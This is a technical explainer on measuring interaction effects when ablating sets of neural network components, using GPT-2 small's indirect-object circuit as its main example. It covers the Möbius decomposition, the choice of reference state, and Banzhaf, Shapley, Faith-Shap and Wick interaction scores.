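# Estimating Interaction Effects from Ablating Subsets of Neural Network Components

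## What does it mean for two removed components to interact?

Ablation tests what a part of a neural network does by removing it and measuring how much the network's output changes. When researchers remove two parts together, the change often differs from the sum of the changes caused by removing each part alone. That difference is the interaction between the parts. It matters in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks, because researchers usually score parts one at a time and then use those scores to choose sets of parts. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that scores for single parts may not predict the effect of removing those parts together.

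### Heads, MLP layers and the residual stream

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long vector of numbers for each one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls these vectors the residual stream and describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in. Attention heads move information from one token's position to another's, and a head "attends to" the positions it takes information from. MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons) work on each position separately, passing its vector through a set of simple units called neurons. At the end, the model turns the stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary,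 and a higher logit means a higher probability. Much of this literature uses GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that has 12 layers with 12 heads each, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLP layers.

The effects of removing components need not add up, even though the components' contributions to the residual stream do. Later layers apply nonlinear operations to the sum, and the output of a head in layer 10 can depend on what a head in layer 9 added to the stream.

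### Removing a component and measuring the damage

Here, a component is any part of the network that a researcher can remove by itself, such as an attention head, an MLP layer, or a single neuron. Removing it means replacing its output with something else, and there are three common replacements.

Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero. Li and Subramani (2026) use it for their main experiments in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. However, zero is an arbitrary value. Later components may rely on a head's average output as if it were a constant, and zeroing the head removes that average along with the information of interest. Mean ablation addresses this by substituting the component's average output over a set of inputs, which keeps what is the same across those inputs and removes what varies. Resample ablation substitutes the component's output from a run on a different input, such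 as the same sentence with other names. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) generally prefer resample ablation because the experimenter controls exactly which information changes and because it tends to leave the network in a more normal state. The choice of method can change the size of an interaction, so any measured interaction is specific to the replacement used.

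The damage also depends on the output metric. Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the model's top token is correct, so it misses damage that shrinks the correct token's lead without changing which token is on top. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct next token, and it can be computed on any text. Many studies of small, well-defined tasks use the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for a specified wrong answer.

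Let Y(S) be the average of the chosen measure when the components in the set S are ablated. The effect of the set is then

Δ(S) = Y(nothing ablated) − Y(S),

so that a positive value means damage. (Loss rises as the model gets worse, so with loss the subtraction runs the other way.) If two components A and B did their work independently, the damage from removing both would be Δ(A) + Δ(B). This is the additive prediction, and the pair interaction is the amount by which it fails:

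I(A, B) = Δ(A and B together) − Δ(A) − Δ(B).

The same idea extends to larger sets, with a correction at each size.

### The indirect object task

The standard test case is indirect object identification (IOI), a small grammatical task in GPT-2 small. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, built it from prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other. GPT-2 small scores the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of their sentences, with an average logit difference of 3.56. Its accuracy is lower, roughly 80% according to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), probably because some third word can outrank both names.

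Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads by working backwards from the output, at each step looking for earlier heads that fed the ones they had already found. They sorted the heads into seven groups. Each label gives a head's layer and its number within that layer, both counted from zero.

| Group | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the position just after it |
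| Duplicate Token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Signal at the second "John" that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Give the same signal by another route, using the Previous Token heads |
| S-Inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Turn the Name Movers' attention away from "John" (S is the subject) |
| Name Movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
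| Negative Name Movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Movers | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | Take over name-moving when the Name Movers are gone |

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident. To check that they had missed no copies of the Name Movers, they removed all three at once (by mean ablation), and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Such a small drop could mean either that the Name Movers hardly matter or that other heads compensate for their loss. So they measured every head's direct effect on the output again with the Name Movers removed, and found that heads which had contributed little before were now the main contributors. This established compensation but did not measure the size of the interaction.

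### A worked example

In *Mechanistic Tomography*, Erramilli (2026) used mean ablation on a single sentence template to remove the three Name Movers, then the eight backups, then all eleven heads, treating each group as one component. The table shows the loss in logit difference for each group.

| | Backups in place | Backups removed |
|---|---|---|
| Name Movers in place | 0 | 0.350 |
| Name Movers removed | 0.463 | 1.869 |

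If damage were additive, the bottom right cell would be 0.463 + 0.350 = 0.813. The measured damage is more than twice that, so the interaction is about 1.06 instead of zero.

In the same four cells, the interaction is also the difference between two effects of removing the backups. That effect is 0.350 with the Name Movers in place and 1.869 − 0.463 = 1.406, four times as large, with the Name Movers already removed. The difference is 1.056. Removing the Name Movers gives the same difference, because its effect is 0.463 with the backups in place and 1.519 without them. The interaction is therefore a property of the pair, not of either group alone.

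Whether a discrepancy of one logit changes the model's answer depends on how far the right name led before the removals. Erramilli imagines a prompt on which it leads by 1.5. The additive prediction would leave it ahead by 0.687 after both removals, but the measured effect would put it behind by 0.369, so the model would choose the wrong name. On a prompt with a lead of 3.56, the average Wang and colleagues found, the right name would stay ahead in both cases. The figure of 1.06 is also a total for two groups. There are 24 ways to pair a Name Mover with a backup, and the table doesn't show how much of the interaction comes from each pair.

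### What the sign means

A positive interaction means that removing both components does more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone. The simplest example is a backup. If either A or B is enough to produce the right answer, which is worth one unit, then removing only one of them loses nothing but removing both loses the full unit, so I = 1 − 0 − 0 = +1. MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris give an everyday example that uses inputs instead of components: a language classifier will still call a long French sentence French if you swap one word for an English one, but not if you swap them all.

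A negative interaction arises when two components form a chain, in which B processes A's output and neither is useful alone. Removing either component loses one unit, and removing both still loses only one, because the pair contributed only one unit in total. The interaction is therefore I = 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the positive case as an OR gate and the negative case as an AND gate.

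The IOI heads include chains as well as backups. The S-Inhibition heads depend on the Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token heads for the position of the repeated name. Vaidyanathan and colleagues, who use the same damage convention, measured all 36 pairs of one S-Inhibition head and one of the nine heads upstream. The interaction was negative in every pair, as expected for a chain, though it ranged from a tiny −0.004 to −0.503.

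However, the sign of an interaction is not enough to determine how the components are related. Redundancy produces a positive interaction, but so can other arrangements. For example, the Negative Name Movers push "Mary" down, so removing them raises the logit difference. Erramilli found that this gain mostly disappears once the Name Movers are gone, which makes sense because there is then much less of "Mary" to push down. Removing both groups therefore leaves the model worse off than the sum of the separate effects predicts, and the interaction is positive, even though a head that suppresses a name is not a backup for one that copies it. Telling such cases apart from redundancy requires the individual effects and some knowledge of what the heads do.

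### Factorial experiments and double mutants

Statisticians would call the four cells above a two-by-two factorial experiment, a design that Ronald Fisher developed at the Rothamsted agricultural station in England. Such an experiment tests every combination of factors to see whether the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Here, a "main effect" is the damage from removing a component from the otherwise intact model, which is 0.463 for the Name Movers in Erramilli's table. In a factorial analysis, the term usually means an average over the levels of the other factors, so the Name Movers' main effect would be 0.991, halfway between 0.463 and 1.519.

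Geneticists define interaction similarly, using mutants. In 1918 Fisher had already given a statistical definition of what geneticists call epistasis. *Genetic interaction networks* describes it as a significant deviation of the double mutant from what the two single mutants would lead one to expect. The extreme case is synthetic lethality, where an organism survives the loss of either gene alone but dies from the loss of both. Geneticists also interpret the direction of the deviation much as interpretability researchers do. According to *Genetic Evidence for Roles of Yeast Mitotic Cyclins at Single-Stranded Gaps*, less damage than expected suggests that two genes work in a common pathway, and more than expected suggests parallel pathways that can compensate for each other.

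Geneticists commonly score fitness instead of damage, so in *The Balance of Weak and Strong Interactions in Genetic Networks* a "negative" interaction means that a double mutant does worse than expected, which would be a positive interaction here. They also often expect effects to multiply instead of add, so a tenfold and a twentyfold effect should combine into a two-hundredfold one. This second difference mostly disappears with logit differences. A logit difference is the logarithm of the odds between two answers, so adding effects on the logit difference is the same as multiplying their effects on the odds.

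### Why removing one component at a time is not enough

An experimenter who ablates components singly fills in three of the four cells and never sees the last. Write a = 1 if A is removed and 0 if it is not, and b likewise for B. The damage in any run is then

Δ(A)·a + Δ(B)·b + I(A, B)·a·b.

In every single-component run either a or b is zero, so the last term is zero whatever the interaction is. Using more prompts or averaging for longer only makes the two individual measurements more precise. The individual damage measurements of 0.463 and 0.350 would be the same whether the joint damage were 0.813 or, because the backups worked only through the Name Movers, 0.463. Erramilli proves a version of this for gradient-based estimates, which approximate the effect of small changes to each component. If two components have no first-order effect of their own, these estimates cannot distinguish a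 network in which the components interact from one in which they do not.

Ablating components one at a time can miss those that have backups. In a perfect OR gate, ablating either component alone has no effect, so both seem unimportant. Heimersheim and Nanda note that real backups are usually only partial, so ablating the main component still has some effect, but one that understates its role. Geneticists call this problem genetic buffering. *Chemical Genetics* describes how removing one gene often does little because others in the network compensate, while removing several at once can have serious effects.

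Removing several components together may do serious harm even if removing each one alone does little. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still did well at the IOI task after losing any one MLP layer except the first, but could not do it at all after losing every MLP layer beyond the first. This contrast does not prove an interaction, since eleven small losses could add up to a large one. Testing for an interaction requires comparing the damage from removing the layers together with the sum of the damage from removing each one alone.

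MacLeod and colleagues point out that anyone who does not measure interactions is assuming that they are zero. Testing this assumption pair by pair takes many ablations, since even the 144 heads of GPT-2 small make 10,296 pairs. They suggest a check that needs fewer ablations, in which a whole set of heads is ablated and the result is compared with the sum of the heads' individual effects. A mismatch proves that some of the heads interact, but does not identify which. A match is weaker evidence that none do, because positive and negative interactions inside the set may have cancelled.

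## How is the effect of removing a set split exactly into main effects and interactions?

Two components have only one interaction between them, but larger sets have many. The interaction of 1.06 that Erramilli measured between the three Name Movers and their eight backups is the sum of 1,785 interactions, one for each of the 24 pairs of a Name Mover and a backup and one for each of the 1,761 larger sets that include heads from both groups. The Möbius decomposition formula gives a value to each main effect and interaction, and the values within any set add up exactly to the damage from removing that set.

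### From pairs to larger sets

The interaction of three components is the damage from removing all three, minus the three main effects and the three pair interactions. Writing out the pair interactions in terms of measured damage gives

I(ABC) = Δ(ABC) − Δ(AB) − Δ(AC) − Δ(BC) + Δ(A) + Δ(B) + Δ(C),

where Δ(AB) is short for the damage from removing A and B together. The signs alternate with the size of the set, and this pattern continues at every order. For any set T of one or more components,

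I(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |R|) Δ(R), summed over every subset R of T,

where |T| is the number of components in T. A subset that lacks an even number of T's components has a plus sign, and one that lacks an odd number has a minus sign. The empty subset adds nothing, because removing nothing does no damage. For a single component the formula gives its main effect, and for a pair it gives the interaction defined earlier.

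The inverse formula goes from the terms back to the damage:

Δ(S) = Σ I(T), summed over every nonempty subset T of S.

Suppose an experimenter ablates three components in every combination and measures the damage shown in the middle column below (the numbers are invented). The formula gives the values in the right column.

| Components removed | Damage, Δ | Main effect or interaction, I |
|---|---|---|
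| A | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A and B | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| A and C | 0.7 | 0 |
| B and C | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| A, B and C | 1.1 | −0.2 |

The interaction between A and B is 1.0 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.7. The third-order interaction among all three components is 1.1 − 1.0 − 0.7 − 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.5 = −0.2. An additive model, which uses only the main effects, predicts that removing all three will cause damage of 0.8, which is 0.3 too low. Adding the pair interactions raises the prediction to 1.3, which is 0.2 too high, and adding the third-order term brings it to the correct value of 1.1.

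A third-order interaction is easier to understand as a change in a pair interaction. Once C is gone, removing A adds 0.2 of damage, removing B improves the output by 0.1, and removing both adds 0.6 of damage. The interaction between A and B is then 0.6 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.5, compared with 0.7 when C was in place, and the change of −0.2 is I(ABC). The change is the same whichever component the experimenter removes first. Removing B first, for example, changes the interaction between A and C from 0 to −0.2, so two components that do not interact in the intact model may interact in a damaged one. Geneticists define higher-order epistasis in the same way. In *Learning the pattern of epistasis linking genotype and phenotype in a protein*, each order of epistasis measures how much the order below it depends on one more mutation.

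### Why the terms add up, and why no others would

The inverse formula works because every measured damage except Δ(ABC) cancels when all seven terms for A, B and C are added. Δ(A) has a plus sign in I(A), a minus sign in I(AB) and I(AC), and a plus sign in I(ABC). Δ(AB) has a plus sign in I(AB) and a minus sign in I(ABC). Δ(ABC) occurs only in I(ABC), with a plus sign, so it remains.

The same cancellation happens in sets of any size. Let R be a smaller set inside S, and let k be the number of components that S has and R lacks. Δ(R) occurs in the formula for every set T that contains R and lies within S. If T has j of the k extra components, the sign is (−1)^j, and there are "k choose j" such sets. The total count is therefore

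Σ (−1)^j (k choose j) = (1 − 1)^k, summed over j from 0 to k,

which is zero whenever k is at least one. Only Δ(S) itself, for which k = 0, survives.

No other set of terms would satisfy the inverse formula for every S. For a single component, the formula has only one term, so that term must equal Δ(A). For a pair, the main effects are already fixed, so subtracting them gives the pair's term. Each larger set likewise adds one equation and one new unknown. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024), which masks parts of a network's input instead of its components, makes the same point about the signs, stating that no other coefficients let the terms reproduce the output for every possible mask.

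The split's uniqueness depends on the inverse formula's requirement that each term count in full towards every set that contains all of its components and not at all towards any other set. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) derives the same formula from four other requirements, including that the terms add up to the whole change in the output and that a feature with no effect takes part in no interaction. Researchers who want different properties use other interaction scores, which can assign different numbers to the same ablations.

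### Möbius inversion and Harsanyi dividends

The formula is a case of Möbius inversion, which Gian-Carlo Rota turned into a general theory in *On the Foundations of Combinatorial Theory I. Theory of Möbius Functions* (1964). A simple case is recovering a shop's sales for each day from a running total, by subtracting the previous day's total. Sets cannot all be put in one sequence by inclusion as days can by date, since neither {A, B} nor {A, C} contains the other, but Rota showed how to recover the individual terms whenever each total is the sum of the terms at or below it in some ordering. For sets ordered by inclusion, this gives the alternating signs above. *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components* (Jansma, 2025) compares the totals to integrals and the inversion to a derivative.

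The formula is named after August Möbius, who in 1832 found a version for whole numbers, where each total is a sum over a number's divisors. Rota also credited Weisner, Hall and Ward with stating the general formula earlier, but noted that they had not pursued its implications for counting problems.

Economists arrived at the same terms through the theory of cooperative games, in which every coalition of players has a worth, the amount its members can secure together. In 1959 John Harsanyi defined the dividend of a coalition as its worth minus the dividends of all the smaller coalitions inside it. If the players are components and the worth of a coalition is the damage from ablating it, the dividends are the main effects and interactions. Ablation damage need not satisfy the assumption, often made by economists, that two separate coalitions never lose by joining. In the example above, ablating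 B and C together does less damage (0.4) than the sum of the damage from ablating each alone (0.6).

Dehez (2015), in *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values*, uses unanimity games to explain why the dividends are unique. In a unanimity game, a coalition is worth one unit if it includes every member of some fixed group, and nothing otherwise. Every game is a weighted sum of unanimity games in exactly one way, and the weights are the dividends. In an ablation experiment, a unanimity game corresponds to a group of perfect backups, because the damage occurs only when all of them are removed. The decomposition expresses any pattern of damage as a weighted sum of perfect backup groups of every size, some with negative weights. This suits networks made of backups, but it can make other simple arrangements look complicated.

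### The reference state

So far, we have measured every effect from the intact model, the reference state. A researcher could instead start with a whole group of components ablated, restore them one set at a time, and measure how much of the output returns. The same formula then splits the recovery into terms, where a positive term means improvement. Both analyses use the same runs, because restoring only A is the same as ablating everything in the group except A.

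Suppose three components, A, B and C, are perfect backups for each other, so that any one of them is enough to produce an output of one unit. Removing one or two of them from the intact model does not reduce the output, but removing all three reduces it by one unit. All the main effects and pair interactions are therefore zero, and the three-way interaction I(ABC) is 1.

Suppose instead that the three components form a chain and the output needs all of them. Removing any one, two or all three of them loses exactly one unit. Each main effect is 1, each pair interaction is −1, as in a chain of two, and the third-order interaction is 1 − 3 + 3 = 1. All seven terms are nonzero, although the network is no more complicated than before.

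The two cases swap when effects are measured from the fully ablated model. Restoring any one of the backups recovers the whole unit, and restoring more adds nothing, so the backups now have the seven nonzero terms. The chain has only the third-order term, because restoring one or two of its links recovers nothing.

| | Backups, from intact | Chain, from intact | Backups, from fully ablated | Chain, from fully ablated |
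|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each single component | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Each pair | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With k components, the simple description has one term, of order k, and the other has 2^k − 1 terms, which are positive for odd orders and negative for even ones. For example, a chain of ten components has 1,023 nonzero terms when measured from the intact model and one when measured from the fully ablated model.

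The algebra shows where the extra terms come from. As before, let a, b and c equal 1 when A, B and C are removed. The damage is abc for three backups. A chain works only if all three components are present, so its damage is

1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c) = a + b + c − ab − ac − bc + abc.

The left side is short because it uses 1 − a, which equals 1 when A is working. Changing the reference state means switching between a and 1 − a in the formula.

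Whether the intact or the fully ablated model gives the simpler description depends on the network. In the invented example, restoring A, B or C alone to the fully ablated model recovers 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1 respectively. Measuring from the fully ablated model instead of the intact one changes C's main effect from the largest to the smallest, and the interaction between A and C from zero to 0.2. Jansma finds a similar dependence using another decomposition, which separates redundant causes from synergistic (jointly required) ones. If the inputs to an OR gate are usually off, switching on either one will probably change the output, so the causes are mostly redundant by Jansma's measure. If the inputs are usually on, changing the output generally requires switching both off, so the causes are mostly synergistic.

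Research on inputs often measures effects from the fully masked input. *Learning to Understand* (Kang, Erginbas et al., 2024) decomposes a language model's judgement of the review "Her acting never fails to impress". The terms for "never" and "fails" are both strongly negative, but their interaction is strongly positive, and all the terms together give a favourable score of 0.98. Masking "never" removes every term that includes it and lowers the score to −0.96. If effects are measured from the full sentence instead, the same change is a single main effect of 1.94. Researchers call terms measured from the fully masked input AND interactions and terms measured from the unmasked input OR interactions. *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (2024) proves that swapping the masked and unmasked states turns one kind into the other.

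### The decomposition in activation patching

Interpretability researchers also call resample ablation "noising". In the reverse procedure, "denoising", they run the model on the altered ("corrupted") prompt and restore outputs from the normal one. Both are forms of activation patching.

Theorem 4.1 of Vaidyanathan and colleagues, published in June 2026, is the Möbius decomposition applied to noising several components at once. In the notation used here, it states that

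Δ(S) = Σ Δ(M) + Σ I(T),

where the first sum runs over the single components M in S and the second over the subsets T with two or more components. They call the main effects natural indirect effects, a term from causal mediation analysis, which studies how a cause acts through intermediate variables. Their formula for an interaction has an extra minus sign because it uses the output Y instead of the damage, but the values are the same as those here.

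The proof is the cancellation shown above. It requires no assumptions about the network's architecture or which outputs the researcher inserts, so the theorem holds for any model. Scores for single components give only the first of the two sums.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the second sum can be large. They treated the 26 heads of the IOI circuit as one component and the other 118 heads in GPT-2 small as another. Across 1,000 pairs of prompts, removing the circuit reduced the logit difference by an average of 4.75, and removing the other heads reduced it by 1.44. An additive model would predict a reduction of 6.19 from removing all 144 heads. The actual reduction was 3.68, which is smaller than from removing the circuit alone, so the interaction was −2.52. The other heads raise the logit difference when the circuit is intact but lower it, favoring the wrong name, when the circuit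 is removed.

The same experiments show how much the direction of patching can matter for a single head. Removing Name Mover 9.9 from the normal run caused a loss of only 0.29, while restoring it to the corrupted run recovered 2.58. Removing Induction head 5.5 caused a loss of 1.08, while restoring it recovered only 0.02. In the three-component cases, the first pattern is expected for a component with backups and the second for a link in a chain. The heads match these cases only roughly, because the corrupted prompt also changes everything else in the run, including the MLP layers. The figures also do not show which other components are responsible.

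The output can also be a list of numbers. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to the logits of the whole vocabulary, so each interaction has one value per token. The paper uses this to show that when other heads are removed, a head's effect changes by the sum of all the interactions between that head and one or more of the removed heads.

### The cost of the full table

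A complete decomposition of n components requires the output for every combination of them, which takes 2^n runs, each over all the prompts in the experiment. Kang and colleagues note that no method can use fewer runs if the function is arbitrary.

The arithmetic afterwards takes little computation by comparison. Applying the formula separately to every set would take about 3^n steps, but a divide-and-conquer method that goes through the table once for each component needs only about n·2^n. The pass for A takes each entry where A is removed and subtracts the matching entry where A is present. The passes for B and C then do the same, each using the updated table. In the invented example, the entry for all three components goes from 1.1 to 0.7, then to 0.5, and then to −0.2, which is I(ABC). The statistician Frank Yates devised a procedure of this kind for factorial experiments in the 1930s.

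For 20 components, the method takes about 21 million steps, which a laptop can handle easily, but filling the table takes over a million runs of the model. A table for the 26 heads of the IOI circuit would take 67 million runs, and one for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small would take about 2 × 10^43.

Researchers can therefore complete the table only for small groups chosen in advance. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) does so for ten GPT-2 heads on the IOI task, mean-ablating all 1,024 combinations on five samples of prompts. Heads 9.9, 10.0 and 4.11 had almost no effect when removed alone but contributed noticeably in pairs. The ten heads came from a circuit that Wang and colleagues had already mapped, so the experimenters had good reason to expect interactions among them. For larger groups, researchers must leave out higher-order terms or estimate the terms from a sample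 of the combinations.

### Responses to ablation and the network's own computation

Any table of 2^n numbers, even random ones, has a Möbius decomposition. The protein study above measured all 2^13 = 8,192 combinations of mutations at 13 positions and converted the measurements into the same number of epistasis terms. The terms contain exactly the same information as the measurements, so they can make a pattern easier to see but add no evidence about the protein.

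The exact sum also doesn't show that the measurements are right. If the experimenter in the invented example had measured Δ(BC) as 0.3 instead of the correct 0.4, I(BC) would change from −0.2 to −0.3 and I(ABC) from −0.2 to −0.1, and the terms would still add up to 1.1.

Even with perfect measurements, the terms only describe how the output responds to ablation, and different mechanisms can produce the same responses. In one hypothetical network, three heads each always supply the right answer, and a later layer needs only one copy. In a second network, head A supplies the answer, B becomes active only if A is missing, and C only if both are missing. Both networks fail only when all three heads are removed, so in both the only nonzero term is a third-order interaction of 1. Yet the heads in the first network never respond to one another, and neither network has to compute a three-way product.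 A researcher would have to look inside the model to distinguish the two, for example by checking whether B's own output changes when A is removed.

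## Why do different interaction scores disagree about the same ablations?

Researchers can report different interactions from the same measurements because interaction scores weight the states of the other components differently. In the invented example of three components, A and B have an interaction of 0.7 when C is intact and 0.5 when C is ablated. The pair's Möbius coefficient is 0.7, the value in the intact model, and the difference of −0.2 is the third-order term. Most other scores average the interaction over several states. Equal weights on the two states give 0.6, and unequal weights can give anything from 0.5 to 0.7.

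### Interactions in a partly ablated model

Suppose a set W of other components is already missing. The interaction of T in that state is

D(T | W) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |R|) Δ(W ∪ R), summed over every subset R of T,

where W ∪ R contains everything in W or R. If W is empty, this is the Möbius coefficient I(T). Otherwise D(T | W) is I(T) plus every higher-order interaction made up of T and some members of W. Pair scores can therefore disagree only if some interaction of order three or more is nonzero.

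An average needs a weight for each W. One way to set the weights is with random masks (lists of components to ablate) that include each of the other components independently with probability p, the mask density. A higher-order term I(S) counts only when the mask includes every member of S outside T, which has probability p^(|S| − |T|). The average interaction is therefore

J(T, p) = Σ p^(|S| − |T|) I(S), summed over every set S that contains T.

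For A and B, this is 0.7 − 0.2p. At a density of zero, it is the Möbius coefficient measured from the intact model. At a density of one, it is the interaction when all other components are ablated. This equals the coefficient measured from the fully ablated model, with the sign reversed for pairs and other even orders.

### Fourier coefficients and the Banzhaf index

The Fourier coefficient, also known as the Walsh coefficient, gives every mask the same weight:

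F(T) = (1/2^n) Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| Δ(S), summed over all 2^n sets S.

A mask counts positively if it removes an even number of T's members and negatively if it removes an odd number. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses these coefficients to find interactions between parts of a prompt and between attention heads. It lists the parts kept instead of the parts removed, which can change a coefficient's sign but not its size.

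To convert between Fourier and Möbius coefficients, let a be 1 if a component is missing and 0 if it is present, and let s be −1 or +1 in the same two cases. Then s = 1 − 2a and a = (1 − s)/2. Multiplying these out for several components gives

I(T) = (−2)^|T| Σ F(S) and F(T) = (−1)^|T| Σ I(S)/2^|S|,

where both sums run over every set S that contains T. For A and B, F = 0.7/4 − 0.2/8 = 0.15.

Unlike the Möbius terms, the Fourier terms are uncorrelated when all masks are equally likely. The variance of the damage is therefore the sum of the squared coefficients, excluding the empty set's, so a researcher can calculate what share of it comes from pairs. The size of each coefficient also stays the same whether effects are measured from the intact or the fully ablated model. However, the Fourier expansion can need many terms to describe a simple arrangement. Ten perfect backups have one nonzero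 Möbius coefficient when effects are measured from the intact model, but 1,024 nonzero Fourier coefficients, each of size 1/1,024.

The Banzhaf interaction index averages the interaction itself over all states of the other components:

B(T) = (1/2^(n − |T|)) Σ D(T | W), summed over every W outside T.

This equals both J(T, ½) and (−2)^|T| F(T), so it is a rescaled Fourier coefficient. (The conversion table in Butler and colleagues gives −2F(T), which is correct only when T is a single component.) For A and B, it is 4 × 0.15 = 0.6.

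Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens showed in 1999 which properties single out the Banzhaf index. It is linear, so the score for a sum of two damage functions is the sum of their scores. It treats interchangeable components alike and assigns no interactions to a component whose effect never depends on the others. It is also recursive, meaning that the interaction of A and B is A's score with B removed minus A's score with B in place. Finally, A's and B's individual scores add up to their score as one merged component. In the example, those scores are 0.5 and 0.3, and removing A and B together does 0.8 of damage on average over C's two states. However, the scores of all three components add up to 1.15, which is more than the 1.1 of damage from removing all three.

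### Shapley scores

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, gives components individual scores that add up to the damage from removing them all. Each component's score is the damage its removal adds, averaged over all possible orders of removal. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn describe this as splitting each Möbius term equally among its members. A therefore gets 0.2 + 0.7/2 − 0.2/3 = 0.483, B gets 0.283 and C gets 0.333, for a total of 1.1.

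The Shapley interaction index extends this to larger sets by treating T as one item in the random order. Its formula is

SI(T) = Σ [|W|! (n − |W| − |T|)! / (n − |T| + 1)!] D(T | W), summed over every W outside T.

The index gives every size of W the same total weight, divided equally among the sets of that size. It equals the average of J(T, p) over all densities from 0 to 1, so T receives a share of 1/(|S| − |T| + 1) of each larger term I(S). Grabisch and Roubens showed that it shares all but one of the Banzhaf index's properties. Its individual scores add up to the total damage, whereas the Banzhaf scores of two components add up to the score of the single component formed by merging them.

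Adding these interactions to the individual Shapley values overshoots the total. In the example, the individual values already sum to the full 1.1 of damage, and the three pair scores would add another 0.2. Two newer indices are defined so that all the terms up to a chosen highest order, ℓ, sum to the total.

The Shapley-Taylor index keeps the Möbius coefficients below order ℓ unchanged. At order ℓ its formula is

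ST(T) = (ℓ/n) Σ D(T | W) / (n − 1 choose |W|), summed over every W outside T.

For A and B with ℓ = 2, this is two-thirds of 0.7 plus one-third of 0.5, or 0.633. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn explain that the index divides each term of order above ℓ equally among its subsets of size ℓ. It is the only index that satisfies both this rule and linearity. The rule also makes the scores emphasise whichever order the researcher has chosen as the highest.

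Faith-Shap treats the problem as curve fitting. It looks for the terms up to order ℓ that best predict the damage from every set, by weighted least squares. *Faith-Shap* (2022), by Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, proves that only one choice of weights produces an index that is linear, treats interchangeable components alike, gives no interactions to irrelevant components and adds up to the total. The fit must be exact for the intact and fully ablated models, and any other set S has a weight proportional to

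(n − 1) / [(n choose |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|)].

With ten components, a mask that removes one of them gets 70 times the weight of a mask that removes five. If ℓ = 1, the fit gives the ordinary Shapley values.

The table compares the pair scores, with ℓ = 2 for Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap. The second column shows how each score weights the mask density, and the third shows how much of an interaction of order s goes to each pair inside it. The last column gives each score for a pair from a set of ten perfect backups, where ablating all ten lowers performance by one unit.

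| Pair score | Weight on density p | Share of an order-s term (s > 2) | Two of ten backups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Möbius, from intact | p = 0 only | 0 | 0 |
| Banzhaf | p = ½ only | 1/2^(s − 2) | 0.004 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 2(1 − p) | 2/[s(s − 1)] | 0.022 |
| Faith-Shap | 6p(1 − p) | 6/[s(s + 1)] | 0.055 |
| Shapley interaction | Equal for all p | 1/(s − 1) | 0.111 |
| All others ablated | p = 1 only | 1 | 1 |

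All six numbers are correct for the same network. Two of the ten backups do not interact at all when the other eight are working, but they back each other up perfectly once those eight are ablated.

### Functional ANOVA and the Wick decomposition

The scores above treat a component as either present or missing. Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance), which goes back to a 1948 paper by the statistician Wassily Hoeffding, lets its output take any value. Let f(x₁, x₂) be the model's output when two components produce x₁ and x₂ and the rest of the model is fixed. Write E₁ for the average of f when a random draw replaces x₁ alone, E₂ for the same with x₂, and E₁₂ for the average when random draws replace both. The interaction is then

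f(x₁, x₂) − E₁ − E₂ + E₁₂.

An experimenter measures this by resample-ablating the two components separately and together, but it has the opposite sign from the damage interaction. For larger sets, the term for T sums over the subsets of T with the usual alternating signs, and each summand averages over every variable outside its subset.

If the draws are independent, f can be written in only one way as a sum of terms that each average to zero over any one of their own variables. These terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of f. For masks of density p, the ANOVA term for T is J(T, p) multiplied by a factor of (a − p) for each component in T, so its value depends on the mask. When p is one half, the ANOVA terms are the Fourier terms.

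Outputs of real components are rarely independent, since two heads that copy the same name will tend to be active on the same prompts. MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris (2023), in *Generalized Wick Decompositions*, handle this by distinguishing E₁₂, where both replacements come from the same input, from E₁|₂, where they come from separate inputs. Their interaction is

f(x₁, x₂) − E₁ − E₂ + 2E₁|₂ − E₁₂.

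If the outputs are independent, E₁|₂ equals E₁₂ and the formula reduces to the ANOVA formula. Otherwise, it subtracts E₁₂ − E₁|₂, which MacLeod and colleagues call the generalized covariance and use to measure average interaction. The terms still add up to f, and the full interaction term averages to zero over the inputs as they naturally occur.

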